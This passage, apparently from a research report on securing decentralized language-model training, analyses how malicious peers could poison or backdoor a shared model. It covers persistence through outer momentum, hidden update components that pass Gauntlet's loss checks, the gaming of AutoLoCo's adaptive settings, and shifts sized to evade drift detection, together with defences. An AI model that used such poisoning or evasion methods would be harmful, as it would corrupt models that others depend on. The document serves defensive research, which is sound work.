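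The second problem is checking that the results are correct. Psyche's proposed solution is to give the same data to more than one client and compare their results. Even honest clients' results won't match exactly, because processors round differently and small differences can change which components rank among the largest. Nous Research therefore wants to measure the normal range of these differences with three metrics: the overlap between the clients' sets of components (the Jaccard index), the total difference in values (Manhattan distance) and the number of positions that differ (Hamming distance).

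The description calls a practical implementation "still an open problem". It gives no thresholds for the three metrics and reports no test with malicious clients. It also acknowledges that tolerant thresholds would let attackers exert a subtle and consistent influence, and that experiments are still needed to measure it. A rough calculation suggests it could be considerable. If Psyche accepted a Jaccard index of 0.9, a client could replace about 5% of its components with malicious ones at every step. Replacing small values near the selection limit would look least suspicious, and with one-bit messages the replacements would count as much as the largest components.

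### Does momentum held by each peer help?

Worker momentum makes malicious updates easier to detect by reducing the noise in honest workers' updates, but the theory behind it assumes that honest workers send their whole momentum. With DeMo's momentum coefficient of 0.999, sending the whole momentum would reduce the variance of independent noise about 2,000-fold. However, a DeMo peer removes some or all of what it sends from its momentum, so the actual reduction depends on how often it sends a component.

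If a peer sends a component at every step and removes it completely (α = 1), nothing carries over to the next step, and the component is as noisy as a single gradient. With α = 0.2, four fifths of the component carries over, and the variance of the noise falls about ninefold. Peng and colleagues found that α = 0.2 also trained better than complete removal, so the setting that trains better may also be more secure.

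Components that are sent rarely benefit more from accumulation. If the components of a block took turns and k were 32, a peer would send each one every 128 steps. Each value sent would combine 128 gradients, and its noise variance relative to the squared signal would be about 128 times smaller than in a single gradient.

But selecting the largest components undoes part of this benefit. If a block of the momentum contained only noise, the 32 largest of its 4,096 components would still all be more than 2.6 standard deviations from zero. Honest peers therefore tend to send components in which the noise is large, and these differ from peer to peer. A robust rule can compare only these messages, which can be much less alike than the momentum behind them.

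Existing proofs do not show how these effects balance. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem does not cover momentum, although they used it in most of their experiments. In one experiment with momentum, three of seven machines sent reversed signs, and an image classifier still learned once the team lowered the learning rate. Peng and colleagues' convergence theorem for DeMo assumes that all workers are honest. It guarantees convergence only if the momentum coefficient shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, but their experiments worked best with values close to 1.

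## Setting the outer learning rate and momentum

Even a good robust aggregation rule lets some error reach the outer optimizer. Outer momentum then applies this error in the round it arrives and in every later round, even after the malicious peer has left.

### How far one error moves the model

Let e be the error that malicious peers add to the combined update in a single round. Suppose for now that honest peers do not react to it. DiLoCo's two Nesterov momentum update equations then give the following.

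1. In the first round, the momentum buffer gains e, and the model moves by η · (e + μe) = η(1 + μ)e.
2. In the second round, the buffer still holds μe, and the model moves by a further ημ²e.
3. In round k, it moves by a further ημᵏe.
4. The total is η(1 + μ + μ² + …)e = ηe / (1 − μ).

With DiLoCo's settings of η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the model moves by 1.33e at once and 7e in total.

| Round | Movement in this round | Total so far | Still to come |
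|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33e | 1.33e | 81% |
| 2 | 0.57e | 1.90e | 73% |
| 3 | 0.51e | 2.41e | 66% |
| 6 | 0.37e | 3.65e | 48% |
| 10 | 0.24e | 4.80e | 31% |
| 20 | 0.09e | 6.23e | 11% |
| 30 | 0.03e | 6.73e | 4% |

The error in the buffer has a half-life of 6.6 rounds, or about 200 inner steps at H = 30 and 3,300 at H = 500. At OpenDiLoCo's pace of a little over 70 minutes per round, the half-life would be about eight hours.

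Momentum also amplifies the honest signal. If the honest peers push in the same direction every round, each of their updates moves the model by seven times its length in total, just as an error does. Momentum therefore increases how far an error moves the model without making the attacker stronger relative to the honest peers. An attack that cancels 38% of the honest progress in every round cancels 38% with or without momentum.

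### When momentum favours the attacker

Momentum amplifies components of the combined update that persist across rounds. At DiLoCo's settings, a component that stays the same every round produces steps seven times its size, compared with 1.03 times for one that changes sign every round. Random noise produces steps with 1.9 times its standard deviation. The ratio of a steady malicious push to the noise is therefore almost four times as high in the outer step as in the combined update. Noise would also cancel over many rounds without momentum, so momentum mainly makes the push stand out sooner.

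Honest pseudo-gradients get the same advantage in directions where they are consistent. The attacker benefits most in directions where honest peers' pseudo-gradients have no consistent sign, such as those of parameters that ordinary training hardly uses.

Timing can also help an attacker, because expelling a peer stops new errors but leaves the old ones in the momentum buffer. If a peer shifts the aggregate once and the operator expels it immediately, 81% of the movement caused by that error is still to come. If a peer shifts the aggregate by e in each of ten rounds and then leaves, the model has moved by 33e by then and will move by another 37e afterwards.

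### How honest updates pull the model back

Honest peers start their next inner steps from the displaced model, so if the displacement has raised the loss, their updates point back towards where the model was. The next table extends the calculation to a single parameter, assuming that H inner steps undo a fixed share of any displacement.

| Share undone per round | Largest displacement | Reached in round | Largest overshoot |
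|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7e | approached gradually | none |
| 1% | 4.1e | 12 | 0.3e |
| 10% | 2.0e | 4 | 0.7e |
| 50% | 1.3e | 1 | 0.3e |

Even a weak correction removes much of the amplification. The model overshoots its original position because the momentum buffer also accumulates the corrections. With η = 1 and no momentum, the displacement would start at e and shrink by the same fraction each round without overshooting.

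Delayed updates can also make training unstable, even when all peers are honest. In *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025) tested a version in which each combined update took effect one round late. They had to cut the outer learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

Honest peers' gradients correct only what raises those peers' own loss. If a backdoor doesn't affect the model's predictions on ordinary text, these gradients barely oppose it, and the first row of the table applies.

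### Momentum before and after the robust rule

Worker momentum and outer momentum both average over time, but only worker momentum makes robust aggregation easier. Worker momentum, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi paired with centered clipping, reduces the spread among honest workers' updates before aggregation. Outer momentum acts on the aggregated result, so it comes too late to reduce the spread that an attacker can hide in.

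In the ALIE example with four malicious peers among 20, the attackers can shift each parameter of the median by 0.16 standard deviations. If honest peers differ only because of noise, worker momentum of 0.9 makes the standard deviation 4.4 times smaller and reduces the shift by the same factor. Outer momentum leaves the shift at 0.16 standard deviations in every round, and averaging over rounds does not remove it because it always has the same sign.

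Xiang and colleagues combine worker momentum with server momentum, which they apply in an unusual place. Before aggregation, the server mixes each client's vector mᵢ with the previous combined vector R:

Mᵢ = β · R + (1 − β) · mᵢ

At β = 0.85, this reduces the distances between clients by 85%. Xiang and colleagues introduced it to reduce the random noise that their privacy guarantee requires, but also tested it under attack without that noise. They trained small image classifiers with 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, for 800 rounds. Each client held two of the ten classes. The table shows accuracy on MNIST without and with server momentum.

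| Attack | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 80.7% → 83.3% | 67.1% → 86.0% | 38.9% → 21.6% |
| Reversed average | 67.5% → 87.1% | 77.4% → 89.0% | 68.9% → 84.8% |
| Mimic | 70.1% → 85.9% | 40.5% → 79.2% | 19.3% → 59.6% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 73.6% → 89.2% | 86.2% → 90.0% | 68.9% → 87.1% |

Server momentum raised accuracy in 28 of 32 comparisons across two datasets, four attacks and four aggregation rules. All four declines came under ALIE, with the median and centered clipping. This fits the calculation that averaging over rounds cannot remove a repeated perturbation, although the trimmed mean and geometric median improved under the same attack. The median's accuracy under ALIE on MNIST also varied by eight to nine points between runs.

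Xiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to honest updates lying closer together. That explanation is doubtful for the three rules in the table. If every vector shifts by the same amount and shrinks by the same factor, the output of these rules does too. As the algorithm is written, the server also mixes malicious vectors, so the result equals a running average taken after aggregation. Averaging over rounds is therefore a more likely cause of the improvement.

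These results are weak evidence about DiLoCo's outer momentum. The clients sent gradient information from only one step per round. The momentum was also a running average whose weights sum to 1, so an error e moves the model by ηe in total instead of ηe / (1 − μ). In DiLoCo, switching momentum off while keeping η = 0.7 would make the step from steady honest pseudo-gradients ten times smaller, so a fair comparison has to adjust η as well.

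### Smaller steps or no outer momentum

The outer learning rate scales every movement equally. The momentum coefficient also determines how long an error outlasts the peer that caused it.

| Outer settings | Moved at once | Moved in total | Half-life in rounds | Still to come after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.7, μ = 0.9 | 1.33e | 7e | 6.6 | 81% |
| η = 0.35, μ = 0.9 | 0.67e | 3.5e | 6.6 | 81% |
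| η = 0.7, μ = 0.7 | 1.19e | 2.33e | 1.9 | 49% |
| η = 1, μ = 0 | e | e | – | 0% |
| η = 0.65, μ = 0 | 0.65e | 0.65e | – | 0% |

The last two rows show the settings of Covenant-72B, which used no outer momentum. Lidin and colleagues cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 after about 110,000 inner steps because the loss and several other measures had begun to plateau. They report that this helped, but they did not make the change for security. SparseLoCo can do without outer momentum because its error-feedback buffers play a similar role for honest peers.

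Dense DiLoCo's performance suffers more without outer momentum. Douillard and colleagues tried five learning rates for an outer optimizer without momentum and found it performed poorly, though they show the result only as a curve. They suspect that Nesterov's correction is especially helpful when an outer update spans hundreds of inner steps.

Two later papers give figures for the cost, neither of them for exactly this change:

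- Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, ran DiLoCo with a single peer and H = 30. With one peer, η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step changes nothing, so ordinary training serves as the version without an outer optimizer. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.317 with the outer optimizer and 2.326 without it. The difference was at most 0.4% at all seven model sizes.
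- *AutoLoCo* includes a baseline with eight workers that simply averages their models, which is the same as η = 1 and μ = 0. A 215-million-parameter model reached a validation loss of 2.869 this way and 2.802 with DiLoCo, after 100 exchanges each. The baseline's rounds also grew from 10 to 990 steps while DiLoCo's stayed at 500, so momentum may explain only part of the gap.

Choosing a smaller η may hurt performance less than removing momentum. Kale and colleagues found that η = 0.4 worked best at small scale, in a DiLoCo variant that synchronizes different parts of the model at different times. Douillard and colleagues tried lowering η gradually during training and got similar performance. An operator could therefore reduce η late in a run, when the model has less left to learn and a large error would do more harm. This would limit how far an error moves the model in each round, but not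 how many rounds its effect lasts.

The inner learning rate complicates the choice of η. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) analyses linear regression with honest workers and no outer momentum. In that setting, when both learning rates are small, only their product affects training. An operator could then halve η and double the inner rate without changing honest progress, but this would double the length and spread of honest updates, as well as the error that an attacker can hide.

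To offset the extra noise from splitting a fixed total batch among n workers, Agarwala's scaling rule divides the inner rate by √n and multiplies the outer rate η by √n. With 16 peers, η becomes four times as large, and so does the attacker's largest possible movement if the limit on update length stays fixed. A limit based on the median length avoids this because it shrinks as honest updates become shorter.

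### Limiting the final outer step

An operator can also cap the length of the whole outer step, η · (Δ̄ + μmₜ), but this does not protect the buffer. Suppose the honest combined update has length 1 and a constant direction. The buffer then settles at length 10 and the outer step at length 7, which the operator chooses as the cap. If a fault in the aggregation code then lets through an error of length 100, the cap keeps the step at 7, but the whole error enters the buffer. The error in the buffer remains larger than the honest part for about 22 rounds, during which the model moves mostly in the wrong direction with the largest steps the cap allows.

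Clipping the combined update before it enters the buffer works better. With a limit of 1, the same fault could move the model by at most 7 in total. Honest updates shorter than the limit are unchanged, but clipping longer ones slows training. Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion parameters without clipping the outer updates, so DiLoCo does not seem to need this limit for stability when all peers are honest.

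### Restoring the model and the buffer

If a check rejects a round after the outer step, the operator has to restore both the model and the momentum buffer. Restoring only the model removes the first 1.33e but leaves e in the buffer, which will still move the model by 5.67e. Setting the buffer to zero prevents this but also discards the honest momentum, and the outer step would then need about 21 rounds to return to 90% of its normal length.

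The solution is to save the parameters and the momentum buffer together before every outer step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, each saved copy of the two takes 80 gigabytes. The lost work is a bigger drawback than the storage, because with 20 peers each taking H = 500 inner steps, every discarded round wastes 10,000 steps.

Rollback should also cover what the peers store locally. Their AdamW averages contain gradients from the discarded rounds, although the influence of these gradients fades over time. SparseLoCo peers also have to restore their error-feedback buffers, or the work in the discarded messages is lost.

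When the operator notices an attack several rounds later, it can correct the outer state without going back. This requires the saved updates from the attacked round:

1. Recompute the combined update without the malicious peer. The difference from the original is e.
2. Count the rounds since the attack, with the attacked round as k = 1.
3. Remove μᵏ⁻¹ · e from the buffer.
4. Undo the model's movement, which is η(1 − μᵏ⁺¹)e / (1 − μ).

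The repair works because the outer optimizer only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers. It does not reproduce the run that would have happened without the attack, since honest peers trained from a model the attack had displaced in the intervening rounds. If they had already corrected part of the damage, subtracting all of it would overshoot, so the operator should compare the loss before and after the repair.

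Delaying when each update takes effect could make some rollbacks unnecessary. In the "eager" method of Kale and colleagues, each peer applies its own new update at once and everyone else's a round later. They designed the delay to hide communication time, but a validator could also use it to check the updates. On a one-billion-parameter model, the eager method reached a loss of 2.69 after 25 billion tokens, compared with 2.66 for a method with a much shorter delay. After 250 billion tokens, the losses were 2.46 and 2.45. However, peers no longer start each round from identical models, which makes robust aggregation harder by increasing the spread among honest peers' pseudo-gradients.

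### Outer settings that respond to the peers

AutoLoCo changes H, η and μ during training, partly on the basis of what the peers send. Its controller computes two statistics after each round: the mean squared length of all updates, called drift, and their coherence,

C = n · ‖Δ̄‖² / (mean squared length)

Coherence is 1 for perpendicular updates of equal length and n for n identical updates. The controller compares the updates' length and coherence with reference values from earlier in the run. If the updates are no longer and no less coherent than expected, it tries a longer round. If they deviate strongly from the reference values, it shortens the round.

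The method then adjusts the outer learning rate η and momentum μ to the new round length. Let ρ be the sum of the inner learning rates over the chosen round divided by the same sum over a standard round, with a minimum of 1. The new μ is the base momentum raised to the power ρ, kept between 0.45 and 0.90. The method sets η so that η / (1 − μ) grows by a factor of ρ, up to a maximum of 1.6.

For example, suppose H rises from 500 to 750 while the inner learning rate stays constant, so ρ = 1.5. The momentum μ then falls from 0.7 to 0.59, and the outer learning rate η rises from 0.7 to 1.45. An error e would move the model by 2.3e immediately, up from 1.2e, and by 3.5e in total, up from 2.3e. It would also fade in fewer rounds.

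These rules assume honest workers, and the experiments include no attacks. As written, the method gives a malicious peer several ways to influence the settings:

- **Forcing short rounds.** If one of eight peers sends an update ten times the normal length, the root-mean-square drift rises about 3.7-fold. The controller divides H by 1.5 after one severe deviation, and repeated deviations can push it down to its minimum of 250. Compared with H = 750, that triples the traffic.
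- **Encouraging long rounds.** Suppose the honest updates have an average cosine of 0.1, which gives eight peers a coherence of 1.7. If one peer instead sends an update of normal length along the honest average, coherence rises to about 2.4. The group then appears to agree more than it does.
- **Widening the tolerance.** The controller estimates normal variation from a few early rounds. A peer that behaves erratically then can make later deviations look ordinary.
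- **Misreporting tokens.** The controller measures a round in tokens and converts it into steps. If it trusts each peer's own count, one of eight peers could report 100 times the true number for one round and cut the next round's steps by more than half.

The cap of 1.6 limits how far any of these can raise η / (1 − μ). Scaling updates to their median length before computing the statistics would stop the first attack, but not the second, where the malicious update has a normal length. Token counts should come from the assigned data rather than from the peers.

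Adapting helped modestly. In a test with four workers, DiLoCo reached a training loss of 2.825 with 100 exchanges, and AutoLoCo reached 2.812 with 73. Lengthening the rounds alone gave 2.831, and lowering the momentum without raising η gave 2.848, so momentum and η need to change together.

An open run could get most of this benefit from a schedule fixed in advance. In AutoLoCo's main pretraining run, H rose from 500 to 700 over the first 27 rounds and then stayed at 750 for almost all the remaining rounds. A trial with trusted peers could find a suitable schedule, and no later participant could change it.

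## Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

A median or a trimmed mean can reject an update only for differing from the others. An operator with trusted text can instead apply each update to a copy of the model and measure whether the model predicts that text better. This test can work even when most peers are malicious, but someone has to run it honestly, and it detects only harm that affects the loss.

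### How Gauntlet scores a round

Gauntlet is the scoring system that Lidin and colleagues built for their 1.2-billion-parameter run and later used in Covenant-72B. It relies on nodes called validators, which download the submitted updates, score them and post the scores on a blockchain. The blockchain then pays the peers according to their scores. The smaller run used DeMo and lasted 20,000 rounds. Each round had the following steps.

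1. Peers uploaded their updates within a short time window. The validator ignored any that came too early or too late.
2. The validator ran quick checks on many peers, always including the 15 whose updates were in use. It checked the timing and format, and whether each peer had the current model. For this last check, peers sent two values from every parameter array, N values in all. The validator computed (1/(ηN)) · Σ |its own value − the peer's value|, where η is the learning rate. A result above 3 meant that the peer was more than about three steps out of date.
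3. The validator drew five peers at random and measured each one's loss score on random training text D: Sᵢ(D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − s · Δᵢ, D). Here L is the loss, θ the shared model and s a step size. A positive score means that the update helped.
4. It ranked the five peers by this score and adjusted their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for multiplayer games that estimates skill from the order in which players finish.
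5. It measured the loss score again on text that the peer had been told to train on, and updated the peer's record: rᵢ ← q · rᵢ + (1 − q) · sign(Sᵢ(assigned) − Sᵢ(random)), with q between 0 and 1.
6. It multiplied the record of any peer that failed a quick check by 0.75, so five failures in a row left 24% of it.
7. It multiplied each peer's record by its rating. The 15 peers with the highest results each received a weight of 1/15 in the average, and the others received none.

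Lidin and colleagues use ranks because loss scores vary widely between rounds, even for a peer that behaves consistently. The order of peers within a round is more informative. They also recommend setting s below the learning rate. One peer's update is noisier than the average of 15, so a full step is more likely to raise the loss and give inconsistent rankings.

The record in step 5 guards against copying. If a peer's update lowers the loss by 0.005 on its assigned text and by 0.003 on random text, the difference is positive and the peer's record rises. A peer that copies someone else's update has not trained on its own assigned text, so its record stays near zero and cancels even an excellent rating. An owner with two accounts could probably still pass this check by training one update on both accounts' text and uploading it twice, though with a smaller margin.

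Gauntlet also pays peers in proportion to the square of how far their score exceeds the lowest one. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, an owner with ten machines could earn up to ten times as much by running them as one strong peer instead of ten separate ones. An attacker who wants to influence the model rather than earn money has the opposite incentive, because ten adequate peers supply two thirds of the average, compared with a fifteenth for one strong peer.

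In the team's simulations, the peer with twice the usual data soon had a clearly higher rating than a normal peer, and the outdated peer quickly fell behind. In the live run, the loss at first fell faster per round than in ordinary AdamW training with 15 peers, which suggests that participants processed extra data to earn more. The finished model and the AdamW model both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts. Gauntlet can therefore distinguish more useful from less useful work, at least when peers are honest.

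### Longer rounds make scoring easier

Exchanging updates less often gives the validator fewer updates to score and more time for each. To score one peer, the validator runs the model on random and assigned test text, both before and after the update, which takes four passes. The table below estimates how long it takes to score 24 peers, about the average number active in Covenant-72B. It assumes 100,000 tokens per pass and a validator as fast as one of that run's peers, which had about 40 seconds for each inner step. Under these assumptions, scoring takes 5.4 minutes, excluding downloads.

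| H | Training time per round | Scoring time relative to training time | Cosine between update and gradient | Test text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 seconds | 8 times as long | 0.10 | 1 |
| 30 | 20 minutes | 27% | 0.47 | 1/22 |
| 500 | 5.6 hours | 1.6% | 0.83 | 1/70 |

The last two columns come from the simple model of noise and drift, with the same invented values as before. For a small step, the loss score is roughly s times the inner product of the update with the gradient on the test text. A longer update increases both the real improvement and the error from the random choice of text, so its length alone doesn't make the score more reliable. With less batch noise, the update points more closely along the gradient, so the validator needs less text for an equally reliable score. Client drift would reduce this gain.

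A score can keep a bad update out of the average only if the validator finishes scoring before the peers aggregate. In Covenant-72B, communication took about 70 seconds per round, long enough for the validator in this estimate to score about five peers. To score all 24, an operator would need five such validators or have to make the peers wait 5.4 minutes. The wait would be about a fifth of each round at H = 30, but less than 2% at H = 500.

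SparseLoCo's error feedback makes the test on assigned text less sensitive, because much of what a peer sends comes from text it trained on in earlier rounds.

### Unscored peers and slow records

Each round of the 1.2-billion-parameter run averaged together 15 updates but tested only five, so at least ten entered the average without a loss test. Gauntlet accepted these based on earlier results from the peers that sent them. If a validator draws five of 24 peers at random each round, a given peer has about a 10% chance of going ten rounds without a test.

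The record also has to average over many tests to be reliable. Suppose an honest peer does better on its assigned text in 60% of tests and a copying peer does so in 50%. Their records then average 0.2 and 0. With q = 0.9, each record fluctuates by about 0.22, so the two peers are hard to tell apart. With q = 0.99, the fluctuation falls to 0.07, but the record's half-life is 69 tests. With five tests per round among 24 peers and Covenant-72B's pace of about 21 minutes per round, it takes nearly five days to test one peer 69 times. A peer that stops training on its assigned text could keep much of its good record for that long, unless its rating or a quick check exposes it sooner.

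### Trust in the validator

In the published design, several validators can contribute to the payment scores, but the one with the most money at stake supplies the list of selected peers and the checkpoints newcomers start from. If malicious, it could fill all 15 places with its own accounts. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could decentralize these tasks.

An honest validator can also disrupt training by failing. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* reported that the validator sometimes ran out of memory during the 72-billion-parameter run, which could leave peers with different versions of the model. The team improved how the software handled such failures.

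Loss scores also require all peers to share the same model. An earlier version of Gauntlet let the peers' models diverge slightly, and the team found it hard to tell whether a bad score came from a poor update or from the peer having started with different parameters. Gauntlet is therefore poorly suited to training methods that let peers apply one another's updates at different times.

### Harm that the loss does not show

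Lidin and colleagues concede that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious behaviour and that a peer can send one bad update before its score falls.

The first weakness exists because the test measures only the average loss on ordinary text. An update can contain a second component, perpendicular to the gradient on that text, that hardly changes this loss but alters the model's behavior on other inputs. An attacker who controls several peers can make this component large. Suppose honest updates have length 1 and a pairwise cosine of 0.1, and the test gradient points along the signal they share. Four malicious peers can train honestly and average their updates, which removes some of the noise. The average has length 0.57 but matches an honest update's loss score. By Pythagoras, each peer can then add a hidden perpendicular component of length 0.82 and keep the total length at 1. At a cosine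 of 0.5, the hidden component can have length 0.61.

This calculation is idealized, but language models have shown the same kind of weakness in practice. *Ghost in the Cloud* (ICLR 2026) found that a single participant could change a model's safety behaviour while still passing performance checks.

Both runs address the second weakness by scaling the updates so that no single peer can dominate a round. But an attacker could run several accounts honestly until all have good ratings, then submit malicious updates from all of them at once. If honest updates have a pairwise cosine of 0.5, nine of 20 places are enough to reverse the combined update. The loss test would catch this only if the validator scored those updates before aggregation. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that one Covenant-72B peer costs about $50 per hour, so nine would cost about $324,000 a month. Payments for honest work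 would cover part of that while the attacker waited.

### Methods that claim to survive a malicious majority

Researchers in federated learning developed similar tests, in which a server measures the loss on a small trusted dataset. They call this loss the trial function. In *Bant*, the server tests each peer's gradient and weights it as follows.

1. It calculates how much each gradient lowers the trial loss, and replaces negative results with zero.
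2. It divides each result by their sum. If three gradients change the loss by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.05, their weights are 75%, 25% and 0.
3. It averages these weights with those from earlier rounds, so that an honest peer does not lose all its influence after one unlucky batch.
4. It leaves out any gradient that raised the trial loss in the current round, whatever its past weight.

A robust aggregation rule needs an honest majority because it uses only the updates themselves. Trusted data makes it possible to check whether each update lowers the loss. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and several updates each lower it, their weighted average lowers it too, no matter who sent them. Neural network losses are not convex, so two updates could each move the model toward a different minimum while their average lands at a point of higher loss between them. The main theorem for *Bant* therefore assumes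 a convex loss.

A variant called AutoBant avoids this assumption by testing the combination itself. It searches for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the trial loss after the combined step as low as possible. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, an earlier version of the same work, bound its average squared gradient by

4F/(γT) + 6Lγσ²/(n − b) + 3D + 2E + 4w/γ

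where γ is the step size, T the number of exchanges and F how far the trial loss starts above its minimum. D measures how much the peers' data differ, E is the error from using a small trial dataset, and w is the error in finding the best weights. The smoothness constant L, the gradient noise σ² and the peer counts n and b have their usual meanings. The bound holds with as few as one honest peer. More trial data reduces E, but D remains. Since γ can be at most 1/(13L), an imprecise search adds at least 52 · L · w.

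The claim to withstand a malicious majority therefore depends on an honest server, at least one honest peer and trial data that resembles the peers' data. Hospitals with private records may find it hard to provide such trial data. This is easier in language-model training on public text, because the operator already has the training data. But the trial text still has to include the less common languages and subjects that some peers train on, or useful updates from those peers will look worthless.

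The *Bant* experiments included training a heart-rhythm classifier across five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a separate public dataset as trial data. The table shows how well the models detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Each score is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that gives every patient the same answer scores 0.

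| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 3 of 5 malicious | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Inner-product manipulation, 4 of 5 | ALIE, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bant | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AutoBant | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| SimBant | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| FLTrust | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Zeno | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Centered clipping with mixing | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

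SimBant compares the predictions a model makes after a peer's update with those it makes after the server's own update. FLTrust compares the direction of each update with that of an update computed on trusted data. Zeno also tests updates on trusted data, but then mostly averages those that pass. Its results depend heavily on the assumed number of attackers, so the table may understate how well it can perform with better settings.

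Bant did less well on F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms. Its score fell from 0.83 without an attack to 0.68 with four malicious hospitals. AutoBant's results were weaker because its search gives malicious peers small weights but never exactly zero. In timing tests by Molodtsov and colleagues, a round took about 12% longer with Bant than with ordinary averaging, and about 51% longer with AutoBant.

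These tests support the claim for small models and well-known attacks, but none of the attacks is designed to lower the trial loss while doing other harm. A malicious majority using such an attack could even take weight away from the honest peers, because Bant gives the most weight to the updates that lower the trial loss most.

### Covenant-72B and later open runs

Covenant-72B is the largest test of loss scoring so far, and the run produced a working model. The model scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, slightly above two models of similar size trained in data centres, LLM360 K2 (65.5%) and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%). On HellaSwag it scored 80.6%, below K2 (82.9%) and LLaMA-2-70B (84.3%). A short final training phase on better data raised its MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%.

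Gauntlet and the other safeguards therefore coped with whatever the participants sent, including faulty and low-quality work. The published figures don't show how many submissions were malicious, and Lidin and colleagues report no test with deliberate attacks. In each round, a mean of 7.5 submissions were left out of the aggregate while 3.1 of the 20 places were empty, so a shortage of places can't explain every exclusion. The team lists failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons but doesn't say how common each was.

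The participants also had little reason to sabotage the run, since they earned money for useful updates. This gave them more incentive to save work by cheating than to damage the model. The developers watched the run closely and changed the reward rules when peers sent late or outdated updates. Good benchmark results are also weak evidence against a hidden backdoor, since benchmarks rarely include the inputs that would activate one.

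At least one other open run did come under attack. Cruz reports that the IOTA project launched an open run for a 15-billion-parameter model in June 2025, and that it collapsed almost immediately under overload and "adversarial attacks", which Cruz does not detail. The project's later Orion-100B run trained a 100-billion-parameter model on only 1.1 billion tokens, using 48 rented processors. The project has yet to open this larger system to untrusted participants.

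*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a training run that was open to the public. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes helped to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the final loss was close to that of a comparable run in a data centre. Each worker held only one of seven slices of the model, and an admission service checked the software package of every node that tried to join.

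Gauntlet's test would be difficult to run with that design, because a validator needs the whole model to measure the loss, and Agora aims to prevent any single party from holding it. Avraham and colleagues emphasize results on resilience to unequal hardware, missing peers and failing nodes. In smaller tests, training tolerated tenfold differences in hardware and got worse only when fewer than about 85% of peers took part in an exchange.

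BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the community remaining on Covenant-72B's network after Covenant AI's departure was planning a one-trillion-parameter model. Such a run would be a more tempting target to attackers, and its validators would need enough memory to test updates to a model 14 times as large as Covenant-72B.

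## Detecting malicious drift across few rounds

A loss test measures what one update does to the model. The operator can learn more from a peer's past updates, because an attacker whose shift is too small to stand out in one round has to repeat it to do real harm. When peers exchange updates rarely, the operator has fewer rounds in which to notice the repetition, but each round covers more training steps.

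### The same evidence in fewer pieces

Consider a single direction in which the model can move. Suppose a malicious peer adds a bias δ in that direction at every inner step, and the random choice of batches adds noise with standard deviation σ, independent from step to step. As in the simple model of noise and drift, the bias grows to H · δ over H steps and the noise only to √H · σ. Their ratio is the peer's score for one round:

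H · δ / (√H · σ) = √H · δ/σ

A run of N steps has N/H rounds. If the operator adds up the peer's deviations over all of them, the bias reaches N · δ and the noise √N · σ, so the score for the whole run is

√N · δ/σ

This does not depend on H. The table uses a bias of 0.02σ and N = 64,000, the length of the original DiLoCo runs. The operator raises an alarm at a score of 4, which an honest peer exceeds by chance in about one in 30,000 tests.

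| H | Rounds in the run | Score from one round | Score from the whole run | Average score reaches 4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 0.02 | 5.1 | 40,000 rounds (40,000 steps) |
| 30 | 2,133 | 0.11 | 5.1 | 1,334 rounds (40,020 steps) |
| 500 | 128 | 0.45 | 5.1 | 80 rounds (40,000 steps) |

Rare exchange therefore makes a steady bias neither harder nor easier to detect in this idealized case, but it makes delays more harmful. A bias as large as σ would give a score of 4 after 16 steps at H = 1, while at H = 500 nobody sees it until step 500. If the operator acts one round late, 20 peers train for a combined 10,000 more steps from a damaged model.

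Attackers who work together are also harder to detect because they pull the group average towards themselves. If 4 of 20 peers share the same bias, each is only 0.8δ from the average, and detection takes about 60,000 steps instead of 40,000.

The operator usually doesn't know the direction of the attack. It can instead check whether a peer's deviations in different rounds resemble each other, by adding up the inner products of every pair of rounds. Independent noise gives products that average zero, while a repeated bias makes them positive. If the noise spreads evenly over m directions and there are R rounds, the score becomes

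N · √(1 − 1/R) · (δ/σ)² / √(2m)

H now affects detection only through the number of rounds, R. The factor √(1 − 1/R) is 0.996 for 128 rounds and 0.71 for two, while a single round leaves nothing to compare. Not knowing the direction of the bias hinders detection far more. With m = 10,000, a bias of 0.2σ takes about 14,000 steps to detect instead of 400, and a bias of 0.02σ would take 22 times the length of the run.

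For convex losses, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) prove in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* that any method needs on the order of 1/(ε²n) + (b/n)²/ε² examples per machine to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. The second term comes from the attackers, and exchanging more often does not reduce it.

### Shifts sized to fit one round

As in ALIE, an attacker can shift its pseudo-gradient by z standard deviations of the honest ones in every round. Its score then reaches 4 after (4/z)² rounds, regardless of H. Eight malicious peers among 20 can hide a shift of z = 0.67 from a median. At that shift, the score takes 36 rounds to reach 4, which is 1,080 steps at H = 30 but 18,000 at H = 500.

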